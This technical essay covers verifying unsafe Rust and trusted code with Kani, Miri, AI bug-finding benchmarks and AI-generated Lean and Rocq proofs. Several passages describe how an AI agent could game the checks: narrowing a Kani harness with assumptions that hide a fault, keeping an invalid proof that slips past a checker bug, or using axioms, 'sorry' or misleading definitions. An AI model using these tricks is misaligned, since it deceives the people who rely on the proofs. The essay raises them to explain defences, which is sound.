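Kani is a model checker, a tool that searches for any input that breaks a rule. The programmer writes a harness, which looks like a test but leaves the inputs open:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn check_first_byte() {
    let packet: [u8; 64] = kani::any();
    first_byte(&packet, kani::any(), kani::any());
}
```

Each `kani::any()` stands for every value of its type. Kani translates the function into a logical formula that has a solution only if some input causes an error, then gives the formula to a solver. For `first_byte`, the solver looks for a `start` of 64 or more that passes the test, and returns a pair such as 4,294,967,295 and 1. If the programmer replaces `wrapping_add` with `saturating_add`, which stops at the type's largest value, no solution exists, so Kani has shown that no input makes the function read outside the packet.

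| Tool | Inputs covered | Code written in C | Aliasing faults | Result for `first_byte` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miri | Those in the tests | Mostly not | Yes | Passes unless a test wraps |
| AddressSanitizer | Those in the tests | Yes, if compiled with it | No | Passes unless a test wraps |
| Fuzzer with AddressSanitizer | As many as time allows | Yes, if compiled with it | No | Fails once the fuzzer tries a bad pair |
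| Kani | All, up to a loop limit | Only through a stand-in | No | Fails, with an example |

Loops are harder, because Kani has to copy the body of the loop once for each pass it might make. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, give an example from Firecracker, Amazon's software for running virtual machines. One of its functions finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers in at most 93 passes. With a limit of 94 copies Kani would cover every input, but the formula was so large that the check hadn't finished after an hour. (If the limit is too low, Kani reports that the result is inconclusive.)

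The team then gave Kani a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. Kani needs to check only the start and one arbitrary pass, which took about half a second. But the solver couldn't show automatically that the result divides both numbers, so the team proved only that the result is greater than zero, which would also be true of a function that always returned 7.

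Delmas and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, credit Kani with finding eleven bugs in four projects that testing and fuzzing had missed. In s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of a network protocol, a fuzzer ran one function 16.8 million times without a failure, while Kani found a failure in 20 seconds. A fuzzer also found one of the eleven bugs in under a minute, so the claim is slightly overstated. The bugs show that Kani is good at finding rare inputs, but none was a memory error, so they are weak evidence about unsafe code.

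### Verifying Rust's standard library

The Rust standard library is a much bigger test. In November 2024, Amazon and the Rust Foundation began a contest to prove that the library is free of undefined behaviour. They divided the work into 29 challenges, each with a target, conditions for success and a cash reward. By March 2026 the contest had accepted four tools (Kani, ESBMC, VeriFast and Flux), and four more were under review.

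People wrote the first proofs by hand. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that they produced 725 Kani harnesses and more than 50 VeriFast proofs in fifteen months, but that progress levelled off around October 2025. Amazon's Kani team then built Autoharness, which writes a harness for every function it can handle. It produced 16,748 harnesses, of which 11,970 passed. The shares below are calculated from Cook and colleagues' figures, some of which are approximate.

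| Kind of function | In the library | Verified by Autoharness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | about 7,500 | 806 | 11% |
| Safe, with unsafe code inside | about 3,000 | 970 | 32% |
| Other safe functions | about 23,500 | 10,194 | 43% |
| All | 33,955 | 11,970 | 35% |

Coverage is therefore lowest for the most dangerous code. The figure of 806 unsafe functions also overstates progress, because 622 of them had no written contract. Kani tried these with every possible input and found nothing wrong. Either they are harmless however a program calls them, or they can cause faults that Kani doesn't check for, such as aliasing faults. If handwritten proofs are included, 989 functions, about 3% of the library, have passed against a formal contract.

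The largest remaining group is the 9,635 generic functions, which work with many types, including types that the caller defines. Autoharness skips them because it can't generate values for an unspecified type. The challenges on atomic types and on `Arc`, which threads use to share data, have no accepted solutions. Strings, vectors and several other very common types are covered only partly or not at all. The library has a new release every six weeks, so the proofs have to be kept up to date. Anyone relying on these results also has to trust Kani and its solvers, which nobody has formally verified.

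The contest led to fixes for missing `unsafe` markings and false SAFETY comments, but it uncovered no new memory-safety vulnerability. Cook and colleagues took this as a sign that existing tests work well, a conclusion that soon looked too optimistic. They singled out Miri, which has found dozens of bugs in the library and runs in its automatic checks.

### What AI reviewers found in well-audited code

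In November 2026, Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported several memory-safety faults in the standard library, some of which code written entirely in safe Rust can trigger. According to Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, the lab used Hyenas, a research version of Microsoft's AI vulnerability scanner. Bae sorts the faults into three patterns of misplaced trust, which some textbook cases make clearer:

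- **Trusting code not to panic.** A panicking Rust program usually runs clean-up code before it stops. If unsafe code calls a caller's function while it is halfway through moving items around, and that function panics, the clean-up may free the same item twice.
- **Trusting a caller's implementation to be correct.** A caller can define a type that reports the wrong length for itself. Safe Rust allows this mistake, so unsafe code mustn't use the reported length without checking it.
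- **Trusting the underlying system.** If the operating system reports that it filled more of a buffer than it did, code that believes the report will read uninitialised memory.

The contest's proofs barely cover the places where all three patterns occur. Autoharness skips generic functions, where most caller-supplied types are used. Kani counts a possible panic as a failure and doesn't examine the clean-up that follows, and it needs a stand-in for the operating system. FORGE's results therefore don't contradict the proofs, but they weaken the inference that finding no bugs meant there were few to find.

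Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, points out that Rust and C programmers treat potential memory faults in libraries differently. Rust programmers blame the library for any unsoundness, however strange the call that exposes it. Many C functions corrupt memory when passed a bad pointer, but C programmers blame the caller. So a fault in Rust's standard library may be one that no real program has ever triggered.

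Anthropic tested AI reviewers more systematically. Its *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns logic bugs, which break an implicit rule about how software should work, often without crashing it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes a benchmark of 21 such bugs, all since fixed, from four open-source projects. A model received the unfixed source code and had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run. It scored if any input made the unfixed and fixed versions give different results.

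Anthropic compared four methods, all using its model Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and checks possible bugs by testing them. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue that the code is correct and looks for a bug wherever the argument fails. In the other two methods, the model directs either a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine, which, like Kani, treats inputs as unknowns.

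| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

The poor result for fuzzing doesn't apply to unsafe code, because AddressSanitizer turns many memory errors into crashes that a fuzzer can detect. A wrong answer gives the fuzzer no such signal. The right-hand column, which matters more for trusted code, shows the results when the model was given the rule the code had to obey. This nearly doubled the score of code review and raised that of informal proof from 8 to 21. Written safety contracts should help AI reviewers in the same way, if the contracts are correct.

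Anthropic then searched for unknown bugs. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that Claude found several dozen ways to make the compiler accept safe code that it should reject. One was a five-line program that reads freed memory, and the flaw behind it dated from April 2019. With the informal-proof method, Anthropic also found more than 100 soundness bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether a small program may run in kernel mode. A flaw found through code review in Caliptra, an open-source security project for chips, could have let unverified firmware run.

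### Less sound bases or cheaper audits

These results suggest that small trusted bases were less sound than many people assumed, even after experts had examined them for years, and that searching them for faults now takes far fewer resources.

The eBPF verifier is the clearest example of an unsound trusted computing base. If all the bugs are in its main source file of about 20,000 lines, that file had at least one for every 200 lines. These bugs can directly threaten the kernel, although most Linux distributions limit the risk by letting only privileged users load eBPF programs.

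The faults in the Rust compiler are less alarming. Anthropic describes them as bugs rather than traditional vulnerabilities, since triggering one takes an odd program. The Rust Project took a similar view of another flaw, an 11-year-old one reported in October. According to *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026), the project gave it high priority but noted that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. Rust's developers already knew of many such holes, and about 178 similar issues remain open. These holes matter most to anyone who treats safe Rust as a barrier against hostile code, because a malicious package can obey `forbid(unsafe_code)` and still corrupt memory.

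The second conclusion has broader support. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a programmer who built fuzzers to find errors in the compilers for graphics chips, then asked Claude to read LLVM, the toolkit that also produces most Rust machine code. Claude agents working in batches of 50 found a bug every four minutes. The fuzzer by then needed hours, but it had already found its easiest bugs. An AI review of the git2-rs library, described earlier, found 25 soundness defects for $44. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a similar search, in which the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini found a kind of flaw he had never before found in Linux.

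Newer models also find more bugs. In Anthropic's test of code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the bugs had been public since 2016, so the models may have seen them in training, but that is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Most of these faults had been in the code for years and were found only once searching took less effort. Code that AI wrote last month hasn't had years of use, and most of it hasn't been searched in this way.

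### How far to rely on an AI reviewer

An inexpensive AI search does not yet amount to an audit, because it produces a list of suspected faults without showing how many it missed, whereas an auditor who approves a module vouches for all of it. In the backlog formula, r counts lines that someone has properly examined. If a model reads 27,000 unsafe lines in an afternoon and finds half of the faults, adding 27,000 to r would be misleading.

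Even strong models often miss bugs. Across three runs, Mythos 5.2 never found six of the 21 benchmark bugs. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification uncovered bugs in the software behind Monad, a blockchain, that leading models had missed in trials. It argues there is little reason to think models have found most of the bugs in the well-tested projects where they have done well.

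False alarms are easier to deal with, though no general rate is available. The benchmark can't be used to estimate one, because a model could submit hundreds of wrong inputs without losing a point. The benchmark runs also found 316 other bugs, of which 189 were already fixed or known. This suggests that many of the findings were real, but the total doesn't show how many suspicions the team had discarded.

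For soundness bugs, Miri can do much of the checking. If a model submits a program with no unsafe code of its own and Miri reports an error, the fault is almost certainly in something the program depends on. Miri confirmed the seven-year-old compiler bug this way. Even so, Carlini, who is not a Rust expert, asked experienced Rust developers to check the example before filing it, and held back a batch of other candidates until people could check them. In earlier work, Anthropic hired outside security researchers to validate findings and help write patches.

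Errors that an AI author and an AI reviewer share are harder to detect. Suppose a program has 100 faults and each of two reviewers finds 80% of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the second finds 16 of the 20 faults that the first missed, and four remain. But if 15 of those 20 come from a misunderstanding that both reviewers have, for example about what happens to memory after a panic, the second can find at most five more, and at least 15 remain. If the author had the same misunderstanding, the code will probably contain many faults of that kind.

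None of these studies measured how much models' errors overlap. Models trained on similar code by similar methods seem likely to share some errors, and copies of the same model seem likely to share more. In Bun, the author and both reviewers of each file were copies of Claude, and none of them caught the unsound `PathString`. Using models from different companies, as the Linux reviewers do, should reduce the overlap without removing it.

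A better safeguard is a check that works differently, such as Miri or Kani, which have gaps that don't depend on what a model has learned about Rust. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* proposes making a model write down the assumptions behind its judgement and then fuzzing them. For `first_byte`, the assumption would be that `start` is below 64 whenever the code reaches the unsafe line, and a fuzzer or Kani can show that this is false.

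This fails if the model also controls the check. A Kani harness can include assumptions that narrow the inputs, and Delmas and colleagues warn that an impossible assumption makes any proof succeed. An agent that has to make `first_byte` pass could assume that `start` is below 64, which hides the fault. A person therefore has to read the assumptions, but they are usually much shorter than the code.

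### Repairs behind discovery

Finding a fault in trusted code doesn't make the code safer until someone fixes it. The seven-year-old compiler bug was reported in Rust's public issue tracker on 4 August and was still open on 3 December, though a contributor was working on a fix. Of the 316 extra bugs from the benchmark runs, Anthropic was still reporting 127 to the projects. By the time of writing, AMD had fixed five of the bugs reported to it in the graphics-chip case.

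Large companies have the same problem. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met in mid-May over weaknesses that an Anthropic model could find, and that the company was struggling to fix them fast enough.

Repairing faults is slower than finding them, partly because it takes more judgement. A reviewer can prove a fault with one bad input, but a fix has to work for every input without breaking programs that rely on the old behaviour. AI can write fixes quickly, and Anthropic is trying to automate them, but someone still has to check each one, as the faulty security fixes for Bun showed.

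Delays in repairing faults also matter more than they used to. When an expert needed months to find a fault in a kernel, most attackers were unlikely to find one. Attackers can now search the same public code with similar models, so a project that delays a repair can't assume that nobody else knows about the fault.

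## Proofs in place of trusted code

Searching for faults doesn't show how many are left, and Kani covers every input but can handle only some code. Another approach is to require whoever writes the code, whether a person or a model, to supply a proof with it, which a small program then checks. If the proof passes, people can rely on the property it establishes without trusting the author or reading the code.

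George Necula and Peter Lee developed this design in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code, partly so that an operating system could safely load untrusted programs into its kernel. Linux's eBPF has the same purpose, but its verifier has to establish that a program is safe without being given a proof. A proof checker receives the proof with the program and only has to check it, so it can be much simpler.

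### How a checker rejects a wrong proof

In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes formal proofs as mathematical statements and proofs written in a language that a program can check. Programmers usually call such a program a proof assistant, and two of the best known are Lean and Rocq. Each has at its core a proof checker that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of logical rules.

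The packet function `first_byte` makes a short example, in the corrected version that uses `saturating_add`. The unsafe line is harmless if `start` is below 64, and the proof takes three steps:

1. The program reaches the unsafe line only if `len` is at least 1 and `end` is at most 64.
2. A sum that was too large would have made `end` equal to 4,294,967,295. As `end` is at most 64, it must be the true sum of `start` and `len`.
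3. `start` therefore equals `end` minus `len`, which is at most 63.

With the original `wrapping_add`, the second step is false, because `end` wraps to 0 when the true sum is 4,294,967,296. No rule permits the step, so the checker rejects the proof. The function's SAFETY comment contains the same false claim, but Clippy accepts the comment.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this arrangement suits AI particularly well. A model that invents a false step does no harm, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Labour had always been the obstacle. According to Kleppmann, the seL4 proof took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of C, and he guessed that a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. If models write them instead, far more software is worth proving correct, and Kleppmann would then prefer proved AI-written code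 to ordinary handwritten code. He expected the hard part to become defining what the code should do.

The argument has held up well, though Kleppmann was a little too confident in thinking it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker. An agent that submits thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes is in effect fuzzing the checker, and if the checker has a soundness bug, the agent could end up keeping an invalid proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind. A sensible precaution is to run the proof through a second checker written by other people. According to Lean (2026), disagreement between independent checkers exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

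### What the checker leaves trusted

A valid proof establishes only that a statement follows from certain definitions and assumptions. What else has to be right depends on whether the proof is about the source code or the compiled program:

| What users must trust | Proof about source code | Proof about the compiled program |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes |
| Specification | Yes | Yes |
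| Axioms (statements accepted without proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Model of the programming language | Yes | No |
| Compiler and runtime | Yes | No, if the proof covers the runtime's code |
| Model of the processor and operating system | Usually not | Yes |
| The hardware itself | Yes | Yes |

(A runtime is the support code that a compiled program needs, for example to reserve memory.)

*Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness in Rocq. Before CompCert can run, a translator turns the proved version into the programming language OCaml. Nobody has proved that the translator, the OCaml compiler or the OCaml runtime is correct. Even so, the proof removed the largest source of the problems people usually have with compilers.

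The runtime caused real trouble in lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One theorem says that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original. (On its own, this would also be true of two functions that copied the data unchanged, so the project's other proofs, about the compression format, matter too.)

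*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know about the proofs and give up early, then had it attack the program. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. More than 105 million runs found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but exposed two other faults.

One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, in the C++ function that reserves memory for arrays of bytes. The function adds 24 bytes to the requested size for its own bookkeeping. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest 64-bit number. Adding 24 to that wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more data into them. This is the same kind of mistake as in `first_byte`, and it was in every version of Lean 4 up to then.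 The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had written any theorems about. It accepted a file's stated size of several exabytes, ran out of memory and crashed.

Neither fault contradicts the proofs, but a user's program can still crash. A proof about the compiled program would have had to account for the runtime function, because the function's instructions are part of that program.

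### The Anthropic and Theorem proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced proofs of this kind for existing open-source software. Such proofs used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The project started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source libraries. Each library comes with fuzz tests, which are short programs that each pass arbitrary bytes to one of the library's entry points.

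EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. For each entry point, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes the method. The programs were machine code for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. Software converted each fuzz test into a formal specification, Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq checked it.

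Trying to prove a program safe is also a good way to find bugs in it. If a step requires an index to be below some limit and nothing in the program ensures that, the proof can't continue, and the point where it stops is where to look for a bug. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

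Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total about 180 million lines. (Keles puts the total at a billion without explaining the difference.) A person reading 200 lines an hour would need 900,000 hours, or about 450 working years, to read 180 million lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. This proof is ten times as long as the landmark 2005 Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts at about 60,000 lines.

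None of this proof text enlarges the trusted computing base, because Rocq rejects any line that is wrong, and a long-winded line does no harm. A mistake in the model of the processor is much more serious. For example, if addition stopped at the largest number in the model but wrapped around on the real processor, Rocq would accept a proof that `first_byte` is safe with ordinary addition. The function would still read outside the packet on the real processor.

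The guarantee also covers only code that the fuzz tests can reach, and an image library that always displays the wrong picture could satisfy it. OpenNET adds that the proofs leave out faults involving threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) and misbehaving hardware. In a separate part of the project, Claude went beyond the absence of crashes and proved that the zlib code in Linux follows the published standard for the format.

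The proofs are also limited to exact programs that hardly anyone runs. The project linked them with musl, a simple version of the standard C library. Anthropic concedes, in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" with a different C library, glibc. Everyone benefits from the bug fixes because they are in the source code, but a compiler bug that affects only the x86 version could still break a library whose RISC-V version has a proof.

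Other teams have started on the more common processors. Zellic, the security company where Leip works, published a proof covering a complete run of an x86 program linked with glibc. This setup is considerably more complex than musl on RISC-V. The routine that glibc uses to compare strings at startup has 316 instructions, compared with 14 for musl on RISC-V. The proof assumes one particular processor model and a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and it does not rule out a crash before the program's main function begins.

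*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the code library behind the Signal messaging app, again at the level of machine code, on ARM. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. At 200 lines an hour, reading the trusted part would take 130 hours, compared with 32,500 for the proofs. The 130 hours is probably too low, since a line of specification usually takes longer to understand than a line of ordinary code.

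Keles objects that the trusted part of such projects is still huge, because it includes a model of the processor and another of how Linux runs a program. Leip answers, in effect, that this modeling only has to be done once, since the same model serves every program for that processor. That is a strong reply, provided somebody does the work. A model that many projects share should attract more scrutiny than one that a single team wrote for itself, but any mistake in it undermines all of their proofs.

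### Escape hatches

Proof languages have a counterpart to Rust's `unsafe`. They let users skip the checking of part of a proof, because someone halfway through a long proof often wants to assume one part and return to it later. The table includes Verus, which checks proofs about Rust code, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

| Tool | Escape hatch | Effect | How to find it |
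|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | `sorry`, `axiom` | Accepts a statement without proof | `#print axioms` |
| Rocq | `Admitted`, `Axiom` | Accepts a statement without proof | `Print Assumptions` |
| Verus | `assume` | Takes a condition as true | Text search |
| Verus | `external_body` | Trusts a function's contract without checking its code | Text search |
| Dafny | `assume` | Takes a condition as true | `dafny audit` |

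Four lines of Lean are enough to prove something false:

```lean
axiom in_bounds (i len : Nat) : i < len
theorem safe_read : 9 < 8 := in_bounds 9 8
#print axioms safe_read
-- 'safe_read' depends on axioms: [in_bounds]
```

The first line makes Lean accept, without proof, that any whole number `i` is less than any other, `len`. The second applies this to the bad read in the `ByteVec` example, where the index was 9 and the buffer held 8 bytes, and Lean accepts the theorem that 9 is less than 8. The third line makes Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on, and the last shows the output. Because a contradiction implies every statement, anyone who imports this axiom can prove any theorem, much as anything may follow from undefined behaviour in Rust.

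`#print axioms` has an advantage over the tools that count unsafe blocks because it follows every earlier result that a theorem uses, including those in other people's libraries. Moving an axiom into a dependency therefore doesn't hide it. Most Lean theorems rely on no axioms beyond three standard ones, so a reviewer only has to look for others. Any use of `sorry` appears in the list as an axiom called `sorryAx`.

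`#print axioms` can't detect a misleading definition. Someone could define "in bounds" to mean that the index is less than the length plus two, and then prove that 9 is in bounds for a buffer of 8 bytes. The proof would be valid and involve no axiom. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates such tricks with seven small Lean files, all of which build successfully. One contains no trick, five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one seems to prove that 1 is a prime number. `#print axioms` exposed two of the six bad files, and rechecking the finished proofs exposed a third. The other three passed every automatic check, including one by a separate checker written in Rust, and only a person reading the definitions would notice the problem.

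An agent pushed to finish a proof may use any of these tricks. As with lint settings, the defence is to keep the statement and its definitions where the agent can't edit them. Lean's comparator tool checks that a submitted proof establishes the approved statement and uses only permitted axioms. Keles considers it the standard way to validate a new Lean proof.

### Who audits the specifications

If people don't need to read proofs, they still have to read the specifications, and AI can produce those in bulk too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that when AI writes the model of a program, the specification and the proof, errors in the model or the specification can go unnoticed.

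Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark in which a model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean. One statement was deliberately wrong: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The model's translation made *x* a whole number. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, so the theorem is about a case that never occurs, and Lean will accept a proof of it. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. Both studies concern mathematics, but a program's specification can go wrong in the same way, for instance by assuming an input is never empty when attackers can send an empty one.

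Teams can also produce more specifications than reviewers can read. Suppose every 20 lines of code need one line of specification. The team in the backlog example, writing 500,000 lines of code a month with AI, would then produce 25,000 lines of specification a month, fifty times what its reviewers can audit. In the backlog formula, d would be 5%, worse than the 1% of trusted code the team started with. The comparison is slightly unfair because full specifications cover far more than memory safety, but it suggests that proving everything about a program could leave people with more to read than before.

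Theorem replies that people can review one specification generator instead of thousands of specifications. Many programming tasks, such as translating code or making it faster, should leave its behaviour unchanged. Software can turn that requirement into a precise theorem for each piece of code. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a test in which models translated 1,276 textbook statements from Rocq into Lean. A generator wrote the specification for each, and an automatic grader rejected any proof that was invalid, proved a different theorem or relied on unsupported assumptions. The models completed 97% of the statements alone. People spent about 15 hours solving the six hardest, after which the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that doing everything by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years.

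The generator was easy to get wrong. Theorem first considered treating two types of data as equivalent if a program could convert between them in both directions without losing anything. This rule would make any true logical statement a valid translation of any other, so "True" could stand for "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem therefore required the structure to match as well. A mistake like that in a finished generator would spoil every specification it produced, which is a good reason to spend the saved reviewing time on the generator.

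The Anthropic project took a similar approach, using one general property, that the program never crashes, for all 239 entry points. In principle, a generator would also suit a port like Bun's. A theorem requiring the Rust code to behave like the Zig code should have caught the call to `debug_assert!` that stopped pages from reloading. But it would have required the agents to copy the old program's mistakes, and it would not cover features that the Zig code never had.

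New features need new specifications, and people who have written them report that it is hard. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that writing the trusted base took more effort than the proofs, which Claude produced largely alone. Setting each theorem in English beside its Lean version made the review much easier. Language models also produced most of the proofs for *libshrincs*, a C implementation of a digital signature scheme. Its reviewers can concentrate on a few definitions, the assumptions and the final theorem, according to *libshrincs* (2026).

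Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* goes furthest in replacing trusted code with proofs. Paradigm built Solidus, a compiler for blockchain programs, and no person read or wrote any of its code. The company expects that its formal definition of the source language, Solidity, still has gaps, and has set public challenges to find them. This is a reasonable way to test a specification, but as with fuzzing a program, there may still be gaps that nobody has reported.
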